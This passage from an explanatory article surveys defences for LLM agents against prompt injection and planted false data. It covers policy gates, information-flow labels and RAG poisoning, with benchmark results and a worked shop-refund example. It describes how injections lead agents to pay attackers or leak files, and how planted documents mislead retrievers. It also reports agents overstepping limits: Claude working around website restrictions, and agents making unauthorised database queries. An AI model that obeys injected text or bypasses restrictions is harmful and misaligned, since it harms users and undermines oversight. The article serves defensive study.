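- The agent may pay only recipients whom the user has named or who already appear in the transaction history.
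- It may set a new password only if the user supplied it.
- It may not make a change that nothing in the user's messages asks for.

The gate takes its facts only from the user's messages and from fields in tool results, not from what the model writes. If an injection leads the model to treat a transfer as approved by the user, the gate still has no record of an approval.

The researchers compared NOMOS with other defences, using the open model gemma-4-26B as the agent:

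| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Marking untrusted text | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Tool filter | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

NOMOS lowered benign utility by 8.3 percentage points, and the tool filter lowered it by 20.8. The filter removes a tool for the whole task, while the NOMOS gate refuses only particular calls. The agent fell for many of the attacks, proposing a call with the attacker's account or password in 122 of the 288 attacked runs, but the gate refused all of these calls.

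Twelve of Progent's 16 failures came from two tasks in which the user had not named a recipient. Progent has a model write a policy for each request, and a request to pay a bill "like last month" contains no account number to put in the policy. The NOMOS rule comes from a general policy, so it applies however the user phrases the request.

The 8.3-point loss is a rough estimate because it comes from only 16 banking tasks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1. AgentDojo also has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one and revised it once after finding that a clause blocked ordinary tasks.

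### Why three rules cover nine attacks

AgentDojo's banking setting has nine attacker goals, seven of which require a payment to the attacker's account. One splits a large sum into instalments, and another hides private data in the reference line of a zero-dollar transfer. The recipient rule blocks both without examining the amount or the text. The password rule covers an eighth goal. The ninth uses a tool that the recipient rule does not cover to redirect a scheduled payment, but the rule against unrequested changes blocks it.

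Yu and colleagues explain this in general terms. Let P be the set of properties that the gate can check, such as "the user did not name the recipient". For an attack x, let π(x) be the properties that its harmful call must have. The gate's decision depends only on these properties, so

*if π(x) = π(x′), a rule that blocks x also blocks x′.*

The number of rules therefore depends on how many different sets of properties the attacks have, and rewording an injection doesn't increase that number.

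The rules do not cover payments to the wrong known recipient. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to an injection by paying someone already in the transaction history, usually a friend of the user. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totalled $41,250. Of that, $40,000 was sent in four instalments during a task in which the user had only asked a question. AgentDojo does not count these runs as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing. The rule against unrequested changes did not stop these payments because it treats any payment to a known recipient as requested.

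Attackers also gain a reason to target the transaction history, since anyone who gets an entry into it becomes a known recipient. AgentDojo cannot test this because its attacks only change text in existing records.

### Recipients the agent finds by reading

The cost of a provenance rule depends on the job. Yu and colleagues wrote similar policies for AgentDojo's other three settings:

| Setting | Attack success, without → with NOMOS | Benign utility, without → with NOMOS |
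|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

Bank customers usually name the person they want to pay, or have paid them before. But a Slack user might ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague has posted. The agent finds the article's address in a message, which is also where an injection would put a malicious address. The rule can't distinguish the two, so it blocks both. Even in banking, it blocks payment of a genuine bill if the account number appears only on the bill.

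The support agent would have the same difficulty. A staff member who writes "deal with ticket 812" hasn't named an order, so a rule requiring the user to name the order would block every refund. The shop could instead accept any order that its own records link to the customer who opened the ticket.

### Mistakes in rules that a model writes

Companies often have written policies already, and turning them into code by hand takes time. NOMOS automates most of this work:

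1. A program divides the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing from a fixed list of conditions. It does this five times.
3. A program compares each proposed rule with the tools' names and arguments, and repairs or rejects rules that cannot work.
4. The program keeps the rules that appear in most of the five attempts, together with the sentence each one came from.

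No model is involved once the rules are in use, and a decision takes a few microseconds.

The checks in step 3 were essential. Yu and colleagues compiled the policies of an airline and a shop from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The model's proposals had structural defects in 37% of cases for the airline and 13% for the shop. One clause required the agent to identify the customer first. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two for identifying customers, until the agent had identified the customer, so no conversation could have got past that point. Another rule would have required the customer's confirmation before the agent could even check a flight's status.

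In a separate experiment, the researchers switched off all the checks. Eight of the airline's 14 rules and three of the shop's five could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, so the checks are still necessary with a better model.

Some rules run correctly but misstate the policy they are meant to enforce. A telecoms policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that forbade requesting payment while a bill was overdue, and this rule passed the structural checks. The researchers noticed the mistake when they replayed old conversations and found that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

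Replays can miss smaller errors. One airline rule blocked cabin upgrades that the policy allowed. In the travel setting, a rule weaker than the policy clause it implemented let an injection create a calendar event. Someone who knows the policy therefore still has to read the finished rules, which is feasible when there are only three to ten.

### Labels that follow the data

A rule that restricts who the agent can send data to does not prevent it from sending private data to a permitted recipient. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling data and passing the labels on to anything derived from it, so a summary of a secret file is also labeled secret.

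CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system whose model writes its plan as a program, uses such labels. As in PerMIT, a second model without tools reads the untrusted text. The software that runs the program labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels before each tool call. In the shop, a customer's delivery address might have a label that allows only the staff and that customer to read it. The software would then block any email that would send the address to anyone else.

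These checks slow the agent down and block some ordinary work. In tests for *ToolFence* with the model Qwen3-max, CaMeL took 13 times as long as an undefended agent, and benign utility fell from 66.3% to 43.1%. Results on its security differ. Across the four models in the *ToolFence* tests, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three other models in *PACE* and found success rates of 0.3%, 28.1% and 36.1% for the most effective type of attack. Both teams were comparing CaMeL with their own systems, and differences in how they set it up may explain part of the gap.

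FIDES, another research system, labels data by integrity (whether an outsider could have influenced it) and confidentiality (who may see it). Once the model's input contains untrusted content, the policy forbids any call with serious consequences. This closely follows Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle that untrusted input must never be able to trigger a consequential action. The support agent could not issue refunds after opening a ticket, just as under the rule of thumb about dropping privileges.

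### The trifecta as a rule, and two policies compared

In February 2026, a study of formal policies turned the lethal trifecta into a rule that the harness can check during a session. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, record every message, tool call and result in a graph, with links from each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Developers write rules in Datalog, a logic language for databases. One of them says:

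*Deny an action if it sends data outside, depends on untrusted input, and depends on sensitive data.*

An event is labeled as depending on untrusted input if it is untrusted itself or builds on an untrusted event, directly or through any number of steps. An agent may therefore have all three capabilities, as long as it doesn't combine them in one action.

In a small test, GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document that contained an injection. With only an instruction not to leak data, it emailed a top-secret file to the attacker in all five trials. With the rule, it never emailed the file and still completed all five ordinary tasks. However, the rule would not suit the support agent, because almost all its replies to customers depend on both a ticket and an order record, and the harness would block them.

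Palumbo and colleagues then used their monitor to compare the FIDES policy with provenance rules of their own, which check whether the user asked for an action and where its target came from. The agent was GPT-4o on AgentDojo, and every row includes repetition of the user's request:

| Added defence | Attack success | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
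| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The two policies stopped almost the same share of attacks, but the agent completed nearly twice as many ordinary tasks with the provenance rules as with the FIDES policy. Those rules can approve a payment even after the agent has read untrusted text, if the payment itself meets them. The full FIDES system might do better than its policy did here, because it includes a planner that can hide tool results from the model. The tool filter let through a few more attacks than either policy, but the agent completed more ordinary tasks with it, so it may be the better choice where a successful attack would do little damage.

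### Permissions for individual values

ToolFence derives its permissions from each request. A model given only the request and a reviewed list of tools writes down the calls the task needs. Every sensitive argument must either equal a value in the request or come from a named source, such as the account number on a particular bill. Each permission has a limited number of uses. Ordinary code then checks the agent's calls. If a call has no matching permission, a second model decides whether the task requires one.

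The named source lets the agent pay a bill that NOMOS would block. An injection in another document cannot change the recipient, but a change to the bill itself still can, as it can under a fixed plan.

Checks on tool arguments provide much of the protection. Removing them raised attack success on Agent Security Bench from 5.1% to 24.0%. The benchmark's flaws affect both figures, so the increase is still informative.

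ToolFence can fail when an attacker deceives the user. In one test, it blocked 280 of 285 unauthorised calls. The other five came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Because the number did come from the user, no check on its origin could have detected the fraud. Long tasks are another weakness. On AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads an attack over many records, 29.4% of attacks on Qwen3-max still succeeded, down from 76.3% without a defence. The harmful step can look like a necessary part of the work, so the reviewing model may approve it.

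PACE runs two checks before each tool call. One determines whether the user's request authorises the call's effects, such as what it changes and how much it spends. The other searches a graph of data flows for a path by which untrusted or secret data could reach an unsafe action. On its own, the path check reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 76.8% to 13.6% in a test on selected cases. In the main tests, Li and colleagues therefore let the authorisation check override it.

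The proof that PACE cuts every recorded path from protected data to an unsafe action applies only to a stricter version, in which a call can never go ahead once the path check has blocked it. The researchers did not test that version, and the evidence for the one they did test is experimental. In a search for new attacks tailored to the defence, the attacker achieved none of 30 goals, compared with 21 without a defence. With so few cases, the true success rate could still be as high as 11%.

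These are the AgentDojo results for the three systems:

| System | Source of its rules | Agent's model | Attack success, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | A model reads each request | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| PACE | Fixed code reads each request | Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% → 0.0% | 62.6% → 59.7% |
| Palumbo and colleagues' provenance rules | A policy fixed in advance | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |

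The rows do not show which system is best, because the models and attacks differ. PACE's figure is for the most effective type of attack, while ToolFence's is an average over six. Attacks on PACE also succeeded more often with other models, at 5.1% on DeepSeek and 8.1% on a GPT model. The losses of utility, small here, may be larger on more open-ended work. In the test on selected cases, PACE halved the share of tasks completed on AgentDyn, from 66.7% to 33.3%.

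### What happens when a label is wrong

All three systems rely on labels that someone has to get right:

- ToolFence needs to know which arguments are sensitive. If the shop's developers forgot to mark the recipient of `send_reply`, the agent could email anyone.
- PACE needs a description of each tool's effects. The tested version can let a call through without authorisation if the description says that it is reversible, sends nothing outside and leaves no lasting change. A developer who described `issue_refund` that way would have disabled the check on refunds.
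- Palumbo and colleagues' rules need to know which inputs are untrusted. The shop's order records contain delivery notes that customers write. If the developers labelled the whole record as trusted, an injection in a delivery note would count as the shop's own text.

PACE refuses any call it has no description for, so a missing description is less dangerous than a wrong one. Data can also lose its label. PACE recognises a registered secret in several encodings, but not after the model has reworded it. Palumbo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each model output depends on everything in the model's input. This catches reworded secrets, but it also labels many harmless messages as sensitive.

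### Misuse without an attacker

Agents also misuse permitted tools when nobody is attacking them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal.

Palumbo and colleagues observed something similar in a group of agents that looked for links between drugs and health problems. The agents needed a supervisor's approval before consulting a US government database of drug labels. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials when this requirement was only in their instructions, and none when the monitor enforced it. A blocked agent asked for approval and tried again, and the group still gave the right answer in every trial.

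The customer-service tests of NOMOS involved no injections either. Without the gate, 66.3% of the changes that the airline's agent made broke the airline's policy, most often because the agent had not obtained the customer's confirmation. The figure falls to 36.8% if one confirmation may cover several changes. With the gate, it was 2.6%. The chance that the agent would complete the same task in both of two separate attempts also rose, from 27.4% to 40.6%.

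In the shop, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% of changes, with no significant effect on how many tasks the agent completed. About half of the remaining violations involved two clauses for which the model had written no rule. One of these clauses specifies where a refund may go. Without a rule for it, the gate allowed a refund to a card that the customer had not used for the order.

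## False information in retrieved data

A rule can restrict where a refund goes, but whether the shop owes one often depends on what the customer writes, which may be a lie.

As well as injected instructions, untrusted text can contain false statements, such as a claim that a vase arrived broken. An agent that relies on a false statement can do harm while still following its own instructions.

A model that never mistook data for instructions would not follow injected orders, but false statements could still mislead it, because the agent has to use what it reads. Parameterised queries have the same limit. They stop a website visitor from running commands on the database, but the visitor can still enter a false address, and the database will store it.

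### A correct plan with false contents

In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A fixed plan protects the choice of recipient but not the contents of the email. Anyone who can send the user a calendar invitation can add a meeting that doesn't exist, and the assistant will then read the correct calendar and send the boss a schedule that includes the fake meeting. An injection detector wouldn't catch this, because the invitation doesn't need to contain a hidden instruction.

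The support agent can also act on false information. Suppose a customer bought a €60 vase, received it intact, and opens a ticket claiming it arrived broken. The agent reads the ticket, looks up the order and proposes a €60 refund. The harness accepts the call because the order belongs to this customer, the amount is below €100 and no higher than the price, nobody has refunded the order before, and the money goes back to the card used for the purchase. Provenance rules don't help, because the claim did come from the customer, who is the right person to make it. The limits keep the loss to €60 but don't prevent it.

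Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe a related problem that they call judgment manipulation. For instance, an author might fill a paper with praise for itself so that a reviewing agent scores it higher. They rate CaMeL as fully protecting an agent's instructions and data flows but not its judgment. Let q be the user's request, d the data the agent must read, and J(q, d) its decision. Their requirement is that

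*J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)*

for every added text δ that is irrelevant to the task, meaning that it would not change a correct reasoner's answer. An agent that met this requirement would ignore flattery and emotional appeals. It could still pay for the vase, because a claim of damage is highly relevant to a refund, and a careful reader who had only the ticket would take it into account too.

### How a planted document reaches the model

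Many agents also look things up in a document store. The shop might keep its returns policy, product manuals and help articles in one, because together they are too long to include in every input. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program called a retriever converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the question. It then scores each text T against the question Q:

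*S(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), g(T))*

Here f and g are the conversions, and sim measures how close two vectors are. The harness adds the k highest-scoring texts, often five or ten, to the model's input. The score measures whether a text is about the same thing as the question, so a false text can score as highly as a true one.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, were the first to attack such a system by planting false texts. For the attack to work, the retriever must select a planted text for the chosen question, and that text must lead the model to the attacker's answer. With five planted texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions in one dataset. The attacker could not read the store or query the retriever or the model.

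The size of the store offered little protection because a planted text competes only with the few genuine texts on the same subject. A small store can be even easier to influence. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes a test in which one planted rule made up 1.6% of a collection of policies, but the retriever selected it for about 85% of prompts. The model did not necessarily obey the rule each time.

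A false ticket affects one refund, but a false document can affect every later question on its subject until someone removes it, as *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes. A falsehood that the agent saves in its long-term memory persists in the same way.

### One false passage among ten

Later experiments varied how much of the retrieved material was false. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), five agents judged 150 claims true or false, with ten retrieved passages for each claim. Without false passages, 7.9% of the verdicts were wrong. One false passage in ten raised this to 40.2%, three to 55.8% and five to 57.9%. Most of the increase came from the first false passage, which suggests that the agents did not simply side with the majority. These figures exclude cases in which the agent declined to give a verdict.

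Tone also mattered. Passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents most often (54.8%), followed by formal text full of citations (42.4%) and rumours (36.9%). The agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims when they were worded cautiously, but only 6.8% when the same claims were worded confidently. Cautious wording did not make false claims significantly easier to detect. An agent that judges by style may therefore penalise an honest source for admitting uncertainty.

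The models in this study date from 2024, but newer ones have a similar weakness. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports that a single plausible false article at the top of the search results caused the accuracy of six frontier models to collapse. The models had unrestricted access to true articles but did little further searching.

### Models that already know the answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, let 14 models search the web for answers to 418 factual questions, and replaced the correct answer in the results with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor instead of the current one. A model is often right to accept a search result over its own memory, because facts change, so the researchers also looked at questions that a model had answered correctly without any tool.

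On average, the models adopted the wrong answer in 68.0% of cases, and in 56.4% of cases where they had known the right one. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer after a search. On a smaller set of questions, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted about half of the wrong answers, and 33–40% where they had known the right one.

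Agents sometimes passed on false data even after noticing a problem with it. In a separate test, the researchers altered the results of calculations. In 88–96% of the cases where two Qwen models passed on a wrong result, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict, and often the correct value too. Across the search and calculation tests, the agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained the false content.

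Written advice helped a little. Telling six of the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced their adoption of false information in web search from 75.4% to 70.0%, without lowering accuracy on genuine results. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge reduced adoption to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy on genuine results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

The support agent is in a worse position than these models because no model learned in training whether a particular vase broke. The agent needs evidence from outside the ticket.

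### Curated sources

A shop can limit its chatbot's document store to texts that its own staff have written and reviewed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the risk of injection low when such a chatbot retrieves only internal material and no product reviews. If an employee planted an injection, the shop could probably identify them. The same reasoning applies to false statements, although an honest employee can also make a mistake or forget to update a policy.

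Leaving out a doubtful source works much better than labelling it. When Yang and colleagues labelled altered search results as low-reliability and told the models to consider the label, average adoption fell only from 75.4% to 70.3%.

Curation can't cover the tickets, though. The shop has to read what strangers write, because that is the agent's job.

### Processing each document separately

An agent that reads many documents at once has a further problem, since one bad document can change how it treats the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a remedy called map-reduce. Suppose a user wants an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department:

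1. The harness starts a separate model for each file. This model has no tools and sees no other file.
2. Each model may return only "yes" or "no", depending on whether its file is an invoice.
3. The harness collects the files marked "yes", and another model writes and sends the email.

Restricting the output matters as much as the separation. If the models in step 2 could return free text, an injection could pass through their answers to the model that sends the email. Because they can answer only "yes" or "no", an injection can at most cause the malicious file to be included. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could achieve the same result by supplying an actual invoice.

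The shop could sort its tickets this way, with one model per ticket choosing between "lost", "damaged", "late" and "other". A dishonest customer could not affect anyone else's ticket, but the format would still allow "damaged", the answer this customer wants.

### Agreement between independent sources

If several documents address the same question, the harness can compare them. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) presents RobustRAG, which gets a separate answer from each small group of retrieved passages and then combines the answers. A few false passages can affect only a few of the answers, so the true answers should outweigh the false ones. The method relies on most of the passages being true.

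Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, tested this and other defences with up to five planted documents per question. The retriever selected five documents in total, so the planted ones could fill every place. Each of the three datasets contributed 100 questions, and the researchers mixed three methods of writing the false documents. The table gives the share of questions from one dataset, Natural Questions, to which Llama 3.1 8B gave the attacker's answer:

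| Planted documents per question | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG | ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 15% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 32% | 30% | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 41% | 40% | 7% | 5% |
| 4 | 55% | 50% | 9% | 4% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% | 13% | 5% |

RobustRAG helped noticeably only against a single planted document, and it reduced correct answers from 79% to 56% when none of the retrieved documents were false. TrustRAG, which removes groups of suspiciously similar documents and compares the rest with the model's own knowledge, did much better.

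ShieldRAG, the researchers' own system, also gets a separate answer from each document. It then searches again for evidence on each answer, leaving out the documents that produced the answers, and combines what it finds with the model's own knowledge. With five planted documents, the attacker's answer still appeared for 10% and 14% of questions on the other two datasets.

ShieldRAG would probably do worse in a shop than it did in these tests. The attacker had only five documents per question, so the first search left fewer for the second to find. An attacker who planted twenty might do better. The questions were also about general knowledge, some of which the model already had. Without the step that draws on this knowledge, the attacker's share on Natural Questions rose from 5% to 14%.

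Agreement among sources is much weaker evidence if the sources are not independent. Suppose the harness checks a yes-or-no question against five sources, each wrong 10% of the time, and accepts the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases. If all five copied from the same source, it is wrong in 10%, the same as a single source. Five web pages may have one author, and a program that counts pages can't easily detect this. Voting also can't help when a claim has only one source.

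### Checks against authoritative records

The shop can settle some claims using records that customers cannot write to. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives the example of a customer who claims that a refund never went through. The payment system's records show whether it did. The courier's records can contradict a claim that a parcel is lost.

The harness should make the comparison itself where it can, because models often detect a conflict and continue anyway. The plan for ticket 812, for example, allows a refund only if the shop's record confirms the loss. Records can also be wrong, such as when a courier leaves a parcel at the wrong house and marks it as delivered, so the shop still needs to let customers object.

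No record shows the condition of the vase when the customer opened the box. The shop can create one by asking for the item back and allowing the refund only after the warehouse has recorded its return. This makes lying less profitable, because the customer no longer keeps both the vase and the money. But an honest customer has to pack up broken china and wait, and for a cheap item the postage may exceed the refund. The shop could ask for a photograph instead, which is quicker but easier to fake.

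### Human confirmation

A person can approve each refund before the harness issues it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a vigilant reviewer can miss a subtle attack, and false statements are especially hard to spot. A reviewer can notice an odd payment to a stranger's account, but a fraudulent €60 refund for a €60 vase looks like a legitimate one. Staff who read only the agent's summary also have less information than was available to the agent.

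Confirmation is more useful if the reviewer has information that the agent lacks, or at least knows which claims nobody has checked. The harness could display "damage: customer's statement only" next to the refund amount. It should add this label from its own records, since agents rarely give such warnings. The shop could also reserve human review for expensive items and for customers with several earlier claims, and accept some false refunds on cheap items.

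### A human clerk with the same ticket

A human clerk who read the same ticket might well refund the vase too. OpenAI uses this comparison to argue for limits outside the model. Companies let customer-service staff issue refunds but expect some customers to mislead the staff, so they use software to cap the amounts and flag suspicious emails. OpenAI recommends giving an agent the same controls that a human in its position would be subject to. It also argues that recognising a sophisticated injection is as hard as recognising a lie, and often has to be done without the necessary context.

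Comparing the agent to a clerk gives a good idea of the loss from one ticket but can understate the loss from many. A clerk might handle fifty tickets a day, which limits how much a shop can lose to a successful lie before somebody checks the accounts. An agent could handle two thousand overnight, and that many false refunds at €40 each would cost €80,000.

The agent's errors are also more alike than those of a group of clerks. Suppose a false story convinces three in ten clerks. If a hundred dishonest customers each send it to a randomly chosen clerk, about thirty get a refund. A single model tends to react to the same story in the same way, so the number could be close to zero or close to a hundred. Over many different stories, the shop might lose the same amount on average either way. But if customers share a story that worked, others will reuse it, and the shop with one model will lose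 more.

Clerks also talk to each other, so if ten customers report a broken vase in one morning, somebody will probably mention it. Starting a new session for every ticket protects an agent against injected text from earlier tickets, but it also prevents the agent from seeing the other nine reports.

The shop can replace this kind of attention with ordinary code that counts refunds by product, reason and delivery address across all sessions. The code can detect an unusual number of claims, but it cannot determine whether they are false, since a batch of vases may really have been badly packed. When the count is high, the harness should pause automatic refunds and alert a person instead of rejecting the claims.
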